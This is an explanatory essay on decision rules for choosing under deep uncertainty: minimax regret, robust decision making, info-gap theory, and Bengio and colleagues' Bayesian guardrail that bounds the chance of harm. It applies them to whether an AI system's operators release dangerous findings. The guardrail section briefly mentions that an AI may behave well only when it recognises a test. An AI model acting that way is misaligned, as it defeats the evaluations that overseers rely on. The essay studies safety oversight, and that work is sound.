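*Regret* in a given state is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret across states is smallest. To build the regret table, we subtract each payoff in the worked case from the highest payoff in its column (100, 80 or 0).

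| Option | Harmless | Race | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full release | 0 | 40 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limited release | 40 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Withholding | 100 | 380 | 0 | 380 |

Limited release has the smallest figure in the last column, so the rule recommends telling only the defenders. Maximin and minimax regret disagree because they measure the loss from withholding in the race state differently. Under maximin, the loss is 300, the damage from the attack. Minimax regret counts a missed benefit the same as an equal harm, so it adds the 80 points the defenders would have gained, for a total of 380.

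The largest regrets of the two options differ by only 30 points, so the choice depends on figures that maximin doesn't use. Withholding would have the smaller regret if limited release gained less than 50 in the race state, instead of 80, or if the leak from the vetted group did more than 380 points of damage. If the group might leak everything, both kinds of release have a largest regret of 10,000 and the rule clearly favors withholding. But if a hostile group might find the weakness first and use it to cause the full disaster, withholding has a largest regret of 10,080 and the rule favors limited release by a wide margin.

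### The case for the rule

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret since the early 2000s, mainly for choosing medical treatments and public policies. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the largest regret as a measure of how much not knowing the true state can worsen a decision. If an option's largest regret is small, it will do nearly as well as the best choice whatever the true state is.

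One advantage of minimizing regret is that the choice is unaffected by a hopeless state, in which the full disaster happens whatever the answerer does. Maximin could not separate the options when such a state was possible, but every option has zero regret in that state, so the choice is still limited release.

Manski objects to maximin on practical grounds, because it can make evidence worthless. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and noticed that in some cases no amount of experimentation would change what it recommends. Manski shows that this happens with medical trials, where maximin recommends the same treatment whatever the results. In common types of trial, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did better on average.

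An answerer's operators could face the same problem. Suppose they can run a test that gives a warning 90 percent of the time in the catastrophe state and 10 percent of the time in the others. They withhold the answer if the test gives a warning and otherwise tell the defenders. The average regret of this plan is 46 in the harmless state, 38 in the race state and 35 in the catastrophe state, so the test reduces the largest regret from 350 to 46. But if the operators include the hopeless state, the worst result is −10,000 with or without the test, so maximin gives them no reason to run it.

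The averages in this example are calculated by multiplying the chance of each mistake by the size of the loss it would cause. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers this a strength, because ordinary statistical tests limit one kind of error more strictly than the other and don't account for the size of the loss from either. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would have to change the payoffs before using the rule.

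*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports that econometricians who study policy choice now mostly measure losses by regret, which is also a common measure in robust decision making. Opocher suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker could owe if they had to compensate everyone for the effects of a wrong decision. This explains why the rule treats a missed cure and a leaked weapon as the same type of loss, even though nobody could collect the payment after a catastrophe.

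The rule also works with a range of probabilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a clinician who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, knowing only a range for the probability of illness. To minimize the largest regret, the clinician compares the midpoint of the range with the probability at which the two options are equally good.

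We can do the same for full and limited release, which have equal expected value when the probability of catastrophe is about 0.33 percent. The forecasters' range of 0.005 to 1 percent has a midpoint of about 0.5 percent, so the rule favors limited release. If the top of the range were 0.6 percent, the midpoint would be about 0.3 percent and the rule would favor full release. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would still favor limited release, because it depends only on the top of the range, which would be above 0.33 percent.

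### An option that nobody takes

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on whether a third option, which nobody wants, is available. Suppose the third option is to keep the answer secret while the defenders build a stockpile against its catastrophic use. In the catastrophe state this scores 100, perhaps because people could then use the knowledge safely. In the harmless state it scores −50, because the stockpile is unnecessary. In the race state it scores −500, because it diverts the defenders from the attack that is coming.

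The best payoff in the catastrophe column is now 100 instead of 0, which changes every other option's regret there.

| Option | Harmless | Race | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full release | 0 | 40 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Limited release | 40 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Withholding | 100 | 380 | 100 | 380 |
| Stockpile | 150 | 580 | 0 | 580 |

Minimizing regret rejects the stockpile, but adding it as an option switches the recommendation from telling the defenders to withholding the answer, although neither of those options has changed. The stockpile has this effect if it is worth more than 30 points in the catastrophe state. Under expected value or maximin, a new option can change the recommendation only by becoming the recommended option itself.

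Limited release beats each of the other options when we compare them in pairs, and loses only when we compare all four together. Its largest regret in these pairs is 350 against 380 for withholding, 450 against 580 for the stockpile, and 40 against 9,650 for full release.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behavior in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) ridicules it with the example of an investor who changes an investment after learning that there is no life on Mars, and concludes that there are convincing arguments for rejecting the rule. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this kind of dependence as very widespread.

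Manski replies that Chernoff relied on intuition and never explained why a good rule must ignore unchosen options. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that a rule should not be judged by such consistency requirements without considering the context of the decision. Manski judges a violation of the requirement by whether it makes people worse off. He points out that when minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Withholding and limited release both pass that test in the worked case, so switching between them is not a plain mistake.

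A defender could add that the stockpile shows people could have gained 100 in the catastrophe state, so limited release falls further short of what was possible than we had thought. But they could have gained that only by building the stockpile, which they would not do if they followed the rule.

*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that, under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't strictly the best in any state cannot change the choice among the others. For example, a shop can sell more of one product by displaying a slightly worse version beside it, but this would not work on someone who minimizes regret. To influence an answerer by adding an option, somebody would have to invent one that looks better than all the others in at least one state.

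Anyone who wants a discovery withheld could still easily manipulate the result by proposing an expensive protective program that would be excellent in one unlikely state and terrible in the others. The replies by Sen and Manski defend the rule against the charge of irrationality, but they don't prevent this manipulation. Operators could partly protect themselves by settling the list of options before they calculate anything, then checking whether removing any rejected option changes the result.

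### Why every rule without probabilities fails somewhere

Minimax regret is harder to dismiss because the rules that avoid its flaw have other flaws. In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum that he developed into a book chapter in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor listed requirements, or *axioms*, that a sensible rule for choosing without probabilities might satisfy. He showed that no rule can satisfy all of them.

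One requirement for a decision rule, from Chernoff, is that adding an option should not change how the others compare. Another is that splitting a state into two identical ones should make no difference. A third is *bonus invariance*. According to TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), adding the same bonus or penalty to every option in one state should not change your choice.

Maximin breaks the third requirement. Suppose the race state becomes 100 points worse under every option, perhaps because attackers already have another way in. The worst payoff from withholding is then −400, while the worst from limited release is still −350, so maximin switches to limited release. Damage the operator could not prevent has changed the decision. Regret doesn't change, because every payoff in the race state, including the best, falls by the same 100 points.

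The simplest alternative is to treat all the states as equally likely and average their payoffs. In the worked case, limited release then averages −70 and withholding −100, so the choice is limited release. But the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the danger into states. If the analyst splits the catastrophe state in two, one for terrorists and one for hostile governments, with the same payoffs in each, the averages become −140 for limited release and −75 for withholding, so the choice is withholding.

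| Rule | Ignores options nobody takes | Ignores splitting a state | Ignores a bonus common to all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz's mix of best and worst | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal probabilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |

No rule can have "yes" in every column and also meet a few milder conditions. These include ranking all the options consistently, preferring an option that is better in every state, and treating the states alike.

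In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) found a conflict that doesn't involve bonuses. Suppose option A yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, while B yields 1 and 2. If we have no reason to think either state more likely, the options should be equally good. They should still be equally good if the second state is split in two, so that A yields 2, 1, 1 and B yields 1, 2, 2.

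A third option, C, pays 2, 2, 1. It is B with the first and last payoffs swapped, so it should be as good as B, and therefore as good as A. But C is at least as good as A in every state and better in one, so it should also be better than A. These assumptions can't all be kept, and Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule must be sensitive to how we divide up the states.

The axioms' support for particular rules can also depend on the payoffs. Milnor showed that only one rule, such as maximin, satisfies certain sets of axioms. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that his result for maximin depends on the possible payoffs in different states overlapping. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those states can also satisfy the axioms. They report a similar dependence for minimax regret.

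Ranking options by expected value with real probabilities avoids this conflict. Splitting a state also splits its probability, so the average doesn't change, and neither unchosen options nor a bonus added to every option affects the ranking. But somebody has to supply the probabilities and stop treating the states alike. An operator who refuses has to choose which of the reasonable requirements to break. For dangerous knowledge, a rule that depends on unchosen options seems less harmful than one that depends on unavoidable damage, because operators can at least control their own list of options.

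### Which states belong in the table?

The list of states matters more than the list of options. If we delete the race state from the worked case, withholding's largest regret falls from 380 to 100, while limited release's stays at 350. The rule then recommends withholding. The argument for telling the defenders therefore depends entirely on the claim that somebody else might find the answer soon.

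If the table includes the race state, however, the rule gives it full weight even if its chance is one in a billion. An equally unlikely catastrophe is enough to rule out full release. Harsanyi's objection to maximin therefore also applies to minimax regret. Opocher reports a related complaint from econometrics, that the states which produce the largest regret are often implausible.

Dominitz and Manski try to soften the choice between including a state and leaving it out. In the usual theory a state is either possible or impossible. They give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, a term from the mathematics of fuzzy sets. Zero means that the state is impossible, and a higher number means that it should have more influence on the decision. The new rule multiplies the regret in each state by its membership, then picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest:

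minimize over options c: the maximum over states s of μ(s) × [best payoff in s − payoff of c in s]

Here μ(s) is the membership of state s. If every listed state has a membership of 1, this is ordinary minimax regret.

Unlike probabilities, memberships need not add up to 1, so an operator can raise the membership of the race state without lowering that of any other. Dominitz and Manski intend memberships to express doubt about which states belong on the list, whereas probabilities express how likely each listed state is.

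In the worked case, suppose the harmless and catastrophe states have full membership. Limited release is then best only if the membership of the race state is above about 0.92, because below that level 380 times the membership is less than 350. A small doubt about whether rivals exist can therefore reverse the choice. But if the catastrophe is also doubtful, with a membership of 0.5, the weighted regret of limited release in that state is only 175, so limited release is best whenever the membership of the race state is above about 0.46.

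Full release can even become the best choice. If the race state has a membership of 0.9, this happens once the membership of the catastrophe state falls below 0.004. An operator can therefore discount a far-fetched catastrophe without declaring it impossible. But a membership of 0.004 is not a 1 in 250 chance, and the theory gives no way to recognize a membership of that size.

Dominitz and Manski test the idea against three conditions. A rule should not prefer an option that is worse in some states and better in none. Impossible states should not affect the choice. If the chosen option is the best one in some state, raising that state's membership should not make the rule reject it. Weighted regret and a weighted sum of payoffs both meet all three conditions.

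Weighted maximin does not. If every payoff is positive, multiplying by a membership of zero turns an impossible state into the worst one, and all options tie. It can also break the last condition. Suppose A pays 8 in one state and 5 in another, while B pays 7 and 9. If the first state has a membership of 0.5 and the second of 1, weighted maximin picks A, by 4 to 3.5. Raising the first membership to 1 makes it pick B, by 7 to 5, even though A is the better option in that state. (Dominitz and Manski illustrate this failure with payoffs that are all negative, but in that case it cannot happen.)

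### The residual state

Dominitz and Manski also assign a degree of membership to the residual state, which the worked case leaves out. Nobody knows the payoffs in that state, but people may be willing to set limits on how much they could differ between options.

Suppose the three listed states have full membership, and in the residual state limited release could do up to 2,000 points worse than withholding and never better. If the residual state has a membership of 0.1, limited release has a weighted regret there of up to 200. This and its regret of 350 in the catastrophe state are both below the 380 for withholding, so the choice remains limited release. At a membership of 0.2, the weighted regret rises to as much as 400, and the choice switches to withholding. The two options tie at 0.19.

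The weighted sum of payoffs is less decisive. Across the three listed states, limited release leads withholding by 90 points. If the residual state's membership is above 0.045, it could change that lead by more than 90 points or not at all, so the method gives no ranking.

This makes precaution a matter of degree. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will make the less familiar option look better than it is. An operator who agrees can write down how unpleasant the surprises might be and how seriously to take them.

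This result depends mostly on the phrase "never better", though. If withholding could also turn out up to 2,000 points worse than limited release, it would not be the better choice at any membership of the residual state. At 0.2 and above, the two would tie. Withholding knowledge could realistically turn out worse, because an answer may prove to be the defence against a danger that nobody has foreseen. A discovery's unexpected beneficial uses are as hard to list as its unexpected misuses, although people can easily imagine that such misuses exist.

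The 2,000 is also a guess. Only its product with the membership matters here, so a membership of 0.02 and a limit of 20,000 give the same 400. If there is no limit on how bad the surprise could be, any membership above zero requires withholding, much as an unlimited loss dominated expected value. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that people may find it hard to assign a membership to the residual state, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find the idea useful.

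### Can a more intelligent machine list the right states?

An earlier paper by Dominitz and Manski, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that intelligence matters most in drawing up this list. They argue that decision theory does not rank one reasonable rule as more intelligent than another, and that fast calculation alone is not intelligence. They propose that intelligence might be a general ability to specify a realistic state space. A person can list too few states and be more certain than the evidence allows, or list too many and ignore what is known. They admit that this proposal still leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as realistic.

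Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current type of AI will do this better than people when data are missing. They give the example of an American election poll from May 2024 with a response rate below 1.4 percent. Of those who answered, 54.4 percent supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who did not answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Asking more people in the same way would not help, because most of them would not answer either. Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who do not answer resemble those who do, and Dominitz and Manski find that machine-learning researchers usually make the same kind of assumption.

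The operators of an answerer have a similar gap in their data, and ten million more conversations would not close it. They see what people ask but seldom what people do with the answers, and those who intend harm have the most reason to hide it.

The argument is convincing about the data but less so about AI. Dominitz and Manski rely on published machine-learning methods for filling in missing values, but how researchers usually process data is weak evidence of how well an advanced model can reason about what the data leave out. A model that knows the literature on bounds could apply it to its own records. They also acknowledge that AI might find a better approach to uncertainty that no human has imagined. Until then, their point that extra computing power cannot replace missing information applies to both machines and people.

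### Does it help to spread the risk?

Manski advises a planner who can treat people differently to diversify. If two treatments are available and nobody knows which is better, the minimax-regret choice is to give each to part of the population, so that only some people get the worse one. Each treatment's share is the other treatment's largest regret divided by the sum of the two largest regrets.

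The formula gives limited release a share of 380 / (350 + 380), or about 52 percent, and withholding the rest. If payoffs scaled with the shares, the largest regret would fall from 350 to about 182. That would be a large improvement for a medicine that only half the hospitals use.

But Manski's simple model assumes that the treatment one person receives does not affect anyone else. This assumption fails for knowledge, because one recipient can pass it on to everybody. If 100 groups of defenders each have an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the answer, the probability that it leaks is about 99 percent. Telling only 52 of them withholds the answer from almost half the groups but lowers the probability only to 93 percent.

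Diversifying works better when leaks are rare. If each group has a 0.05 percent chance of leaking, telling 52 groups instead of 100 reduces the chance of at least one leak from about 4.9 to 2.6 percent, nearly in proportion to the number told. But one capable group may be able to write a repair that everyone can install, so the other 99 would not need the answer. In that case, choosing a few recipients for their skill and discretion would work better than telling any fixed share of the groups.

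The operator could also toss a weighted coin, with a 52 percent chance of telling the defenders and a 48 percent chance of withholding. The average regret would then be 182 in both the race and catastrophe states. But the operator still either releases the answer or doesn't, and a wrong choice does as much harm as it would without the coin.

Spreading the risk across many different answers comes closer to Manski's setting. If an answerer has found a hundred software flaws and nobody knows whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more, disclosing about half of them limits the damage from being wrong either way. This works only if each mistake is small enough to recover from. With a hundred designs for dangerous pathogens, releasing the wrong one could cause the whole disaster even if all the others stayed secret.

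## Is an answer that does acceptably in most futures good enough?

Maximin judges an option by its worst payoff, and minimax regret by its largest regret. An operator could instead decide what result would be acceptable and choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of futures. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this rule *robust satisficing* and propose it as an alternative to maximizing expected value when uncertainty is severe. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough.

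### Robust decision making

The rule usually comes as part of a longer procedure, *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Planners often forecast the future and then look for a plan that suits the forecast. In robust decision making, they start with a plan and look for the futures that would break it:

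1. The people involved list their options, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. An algorithm searches for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The planners compare the options' weaknesses and costs, then amend an option to deal with the conditions that broke it.
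5. They test the amended option, look for new futures that break it, and repeat the process until further rounds bring little improvement.

Looking for an acceptable answer reduces what anyone has to forecast. Helgeson gives the example of Boston's reservoirs, which count as failing if the chance of meeting the city's demand in a given year drops below 95 percent. Analysts worked backwards from that standard to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would cause a failure. Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the region is to become too dry, without forecasting its climate in detail.

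### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people, and the rules for running its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. Scientists expect the river to get drier but don't know how fast. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dams, explains in its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) how it compared possible new rules. It combined 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting reservoir levels to get 1,200 possible futures from 2027 to 2060.

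One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet every month, because that is ten feet above the minimum level for generating power. The bureau defined the robustness of a set of rules as the percentage of futures in which it met the goal. It then used an algorithm to find the measure of river flow that best predicted failure. Under a proposal called Supply Driven, the lake is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during the worst ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) From 2012 to 2021, the flow averaged 11.8 million. People can therefore agree, without agreeing on a climate forecast, that the proposal will probably miss this goal unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

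The bureau's 2012 study of the same river shows how planners amend an option. The existing rules failed the states on the lower river if the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The planners assembled packages of measures, such as desalination and water conservation, that would start only when lake levels and recent flows fell below set values. They tested the packages across 23,508 futures.

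The bureau also put a version of its model online so that outsiders could design and test their own versions of the new rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered, and their designs helped shape one of the official proposals. The operators of an answerer could not invite the public to help in this way without revealing what they had found.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), published in July, reports that despite all this analysis, the seven states had still not reached a consensus after four years of work. It also warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilize the reservoirs. The bureau had intended to adopt rules lasting about 20 years, but instead proposed a ten-year framework that leaves room to adapt. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department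 Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the framework's adoption in August, with operating rules for the first two years. The states could use the model to learn which droughts would make a plan fail, but it could not tell them how to divide the shortages among themselves.

### Testing a release decision

Suppose an answerer has found a weakness in widely used software, and its operators look ten years ahead. They could vary four things they don't know:

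| Uncertainty | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Hostile groups able to exploit the weakness | None, or at least one |
| Time until somebody else finds it | 3, 12 or 36 months, or more than ten years |
| Time defenders need to repair it | 1, 6 or 24 months |
| Time until the vetted group leaks it | 3 or 12 months, or never |

These invented values give 72 futures. An option fails if a hostile group knows about the weakness for more than a month before the repair is ready. Under full release, everyone learns about it immediately. Under limited release, the defenders start work immediately, and hostile groups learn about it as soon as it leaks or somebody else finds it. If the operators withhold it, defenders and hostile groups both learn about it when somebody else finds it.

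Limited release passes in 56 of the 72 futures, withholding in 54 and full release in 48. Limited release fails when there is a hostile group and the secret gets out too long before the repair is finished. The operators could divide the details among the defenders so that none of them can leak the whole weakness alone. If this stops all leaks, limited release passes in 63 futures.

The nine remaining failures combine a slow repair with a quick rediscovery. Hiring more engineers might cut the longest repair from 24 months to 12, which would raise the count to 66. In the last six, somebody else finds the weakness within three months and the repair takes at least six months. Changing who receives the answer cannot prevent these failures, so the operators would need a different remedy, such as a plan to switch off the affected systems.

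### Where the standard comes from

In the worked case, the result depends on how large a loss the operator will tolerate, as it did for precautionary rules that count only harms above a threshold. At a limit of 100, every option exceeds the limit in at least one future. At 320, only withholding stays within the limit in every future. At 400, limited release does too, and it brings more benefit than withholding.

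The method doesn't determine whether 320 or 400 is the right limit, so an operator who already wanted to withhold or share the answer could pick a limit that supports that choice. Operators can guard against this by setting the limit before they see any results and by checking how far they could move it without changing the decision.

RAND's analysts often call a result acceptable if its regret is small enough. If the largest tolerable regret is 360, limited release is the only option that stays within that limit in every state, because withholding has a regret of 380 in the race state. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) argue for a fixed standard instead. One of their reasons is that adding an option can change which of the others have acceptable regret, just as the unwanted stockpile changed the minimax-regret choice.

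Their other reason is that regret can be zero even in a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could stop it, every option would have zero regret. Under a fixed standard, every option would fail in that future. This would lower all their scores equally, so it wouldn't change which option passes most often.

### Does counting futures smuggle in probabilities?

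One of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges to robust satisficing is that it may rely on the probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Somebody has to decide how much each future counts before they can say that an option does acceptably in "most" futures.

If the analysts in the software example split "more than ten years" into "10 to 50 years" and "more than 50 years", there are now 90 futures. Withholding passes in 72 of them and limited release passes in 71. The split has reversed their order, although the analysts have learned nothing new about the weakness or the people who might exploit it.

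Counting the futures in which an answer does acceptably is equivalent to treating all futures as equally likely and scoring each acceptable result 1 and each unacceptable one 0. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta said this openly in an influential 1972 paper on robustness. The method therefore has the same flaw as the rule that averages payoffs as if all states were equally likely.

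The count also treats the uncertainties as independent, though they may be linked. If many people work on a problem, somebody will probably rediscover the answer sooner, and more of those people may be able to misuse it. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* uses the Colorado basin to illustrate how assuming that uncertainties are uniform and independent could affect which policies look most robust.

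One response is to count the probability distributions under which an option has an acceptable expected value, instead of counting futures. But if people give each distribution a probability of being correct, those distributions combine into a single probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should act as if it were about 1 in 200.

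Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. On one view, vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, and none of the distributions in the set is the correct one. A measure of how many distributions favor an option is then not a probability, because it does not express the chance that any of them is correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because researchers in this field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if correct ones existed. They also concede that the reply helps little when analysts count futures rather than distributions, as they usually do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

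Even if the reply succeeds, somebody still has to choose the measure. Suppose the harmless state has a 90 percent probability, the chance of catastrophe is between 0.005 and 1 percent, and an acceptable option must have an expected value of at least 50. Full release passes if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.44 percent. That covers 44 percent of the range on an ordinary scale, but 84 percent on a logarithmic one, where each tenfold increase takes equal space. Limited release passes throughout the range, so the choice of scale doesn't affect its score. The objection is therefore most serious when no option passes across nearly the whole range.

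### Why settle for good enough?

The other challenge is that even if robustness matters, an operator could look for the option that is *best* in the most futures. Simon's argument for satisficing doesn't answer this, because it applies to people who save effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first good enough one, whereas robust satisficing compares options that are all available together.

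Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for a better justification of robust satisficing. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Choosing the option that is best under the most distributions is like an election in which each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing is like *approval voting*, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

In an ordinary election, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose limited release is best under 60 percent of the distributions and full release under 40 percent. If the operators list two versions of limited release, one for ten groups of defenders and one for twelve, each version may be best under only 30 percent, and full release wins. Approval voting avoids this because when one version is best under a distribution, the other is usually acceptable under it too. This protection is useful because operators can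 divide almost any option into versions, but it requires a standard of acceptability that doesn't depend on which options are available.

This answers only part of the challenge, because it shows that satisficing has an advantage over just one way of optimizing. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods with no standard of acceptability might be better than both.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends robust decision making differently, as a practical procedure for institutions. Following it may lead to better results than trying to calculate expected value, even if expected value is what makes a decision right. One reason is *overfitting*. An elaborate model based on little data can match chance patterns in that data so closely that it predicts new cases worse than a simpler model would.

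Something similar can happen when an operator optimizes within a simplified model. In the worked case, if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 400 and the harmless state has a probability of 0.9, the expected value of full release is 8 points higher than that of limited release. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, full release is 64 points worse. An operator who requires an expected value of at least 50 points at both probabilities would choose limited release, giving up a small gain that might exist only because the estimate is wrong.

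The argument shows that a simpler rule can do better, but not that this one will. A model with thousands of futures is not simple, and its ranges and standards are also guesses. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way. For catastrophes, that evidence may never come in time to be useful.

### Info-gap theory

*Info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, is a related method that starts from a best guess. The decision maker sets a standard and asks how wrong the guess could be before each option might fail to meet it. The best option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

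Suppose the best guess for the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and the standard is again an expected value of at least 50. Full release meets the standard up to a chance of 0.44 percent, and limited release up to about 2.8 percent, so limited release allows for a much larger error in the guess. If the standard were 65, limited release could never meet it, and the rule would lead to full release.

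Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has objected that this is a form of maximin applied around a best estimate. The objection is usually named after his 2012 paper, "Fooled by local robustness". The search moves outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't show what happens farther away.

For example, suppose the operators guess that rivals are 24 months behind. One plan fails only if the true figure is between 12 and 14 months, because defenders will be replacing their software then. Another plan fails if the figure is below 10 months. The guess must be off by at least 10 months before the first plan can fail and by more than 14 before the second can, so info-gap theory favors the second. But if the rivals are only five months behind, the first plan works and the second fails.

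*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* replies to the comparison with maximin that such methods are valuable largely because they help people build models and find options, not because they provide a new rule for the final choice. This is a good defence of robust decision making, in which people repeatedly look for new options and new failures, but it doesn't make a search around a bad guess more reliable. Under deep uncertainty, when experts may disagree by orders of magnitude, the operators have little reason to think the truth is close to their guess.

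### How bad is a failure?

A count of passes and failures leaves out how bad each failure is. If the limit in the worked case is a loss of 100, limited release fails in the catastrophe state with a loss of 350, and full release fails there with a loss of 10,000. The rule ranks them equally. Helgeson describes this loss of detail as a trade-off of working backwards from a standard. Fewer categories make the forecast more credible, but each category contains very different outcomes. Info-gap theory has the same weakness, since a small failure ends the search just as a huge one does.

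The omission matters most when harm has a fat tail. An option that passes in 99 percent of futures and ends in ruin in the rest would rank above one that passes in 95 percent and causes only moderate losses in the others. The worst futures may also be missing from the sample. In the earlier example of a very fat tail, over 99 percent of the average harm came from one case in a thousand. Analysts who drew 1,200 futures at random from that distribution would have a 30 percent chance of missing every such case. They can reduce this danger by deliberately searching for extreme futures. The Bureau of Reclamation included river flows outside the historical record for a similar reason.

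Operators can also make avoiding ruin a separate requirement. They would first reject any option that leads to ruin in a plausible future, then count the futures in which each remaining option keeps ordinary losses within the limit. In the worked case, this rules out full release, whatever the limit on ordinary losses. It also rules out limited release if the vetted group might leak the whole answer.

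If the requirement rules out every option, the operators can amend the options, as in any other round of robust decision making. If no amendment removes the risk of ruin, they still need at least rough probabilities to choose between the options.

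## Can a machine bound the harm of an answer before giving it?

In every rule so far that uses probabilities, people have had to supply them. A machine might instead calculate the chance that an answer will cause harm before releasing it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, aiming for an upper bound on the chance of harm rather than a best estimate. A *guardrail*, a program that checks each output, would then block any answer whose bound is too high.

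Developers already test AI systems for dangerous answers before release, but Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these tests are spot checks. A system that passes may still be dangerous, because attackers think of things that testers did not, and an AI may behave well only when it recognizes a test. A guardrail would instead check each answer to a user's question before the system gives it.

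### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories about the world all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. If they vote on how likely an action is to cause harm, the others may outvote the member who is right. If they instead adopt the most pessimistic member's estimate, it will be at least as high as the right member's.

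Theories are seldom equally plausible, so the proposal weights them. A theory's *prior* weight reflects how plausible it is before any evidence comes in. Its *posterior* weight is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability the theory assigned to the data later observed. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to any proposed answer.

Proposition 3.3 in the paper leads to what we can call the *product rule*. For each theory, multiply its posterior weight by the probability of harm it gives, and pick the theory with the largest product. Write D for the data, x for the answer and its context, H = 1 for the event that harm occurs, τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the one with the largest product. Once there is enough data,

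P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other. So if another theory still has the largest product of weight and probability of harm, it must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

This requires that the theories be countable, meaning that they could be numbered in a list, even an endless one, and that the true theory be on the list with a prior weight above zero. No two theories may make identical predictions. The observations must also be independent draws from a source that doesn't change, which is unrealistic for a machine whose questioners keep changing their tactics. The proposition guarantees that some amount of data is enough but doesn't give the amount.

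Proposition 4.5 drops the assumptions about independence and distinct theories. It uses a *cutoff rule*, which ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in this set, I(α), gives. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every answer,

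P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the maximum over τ in I(α) of P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

The guarantee works because the evidence is unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. Bad luck can reduce the true theory's weight, but the chance that it *ever* falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the weight to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make a profit. The chance that such a share ever rises twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting to sell at that price. So a small enough α will probably keep the true theory in the set, and the maximum over the set will then be at least as high as the true theory's figure.

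### How a cautious rule can accept more

Suppose four theories remain, and the operators reject any answer whose chance of harm is above 0.01.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight as a share of the running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The weighted average of the probabilities of harm is 0.021, so operators who use the average reject the answer. The product rule selects theory D and gives a bound of 0.30, so operators who use that rule also reject it.

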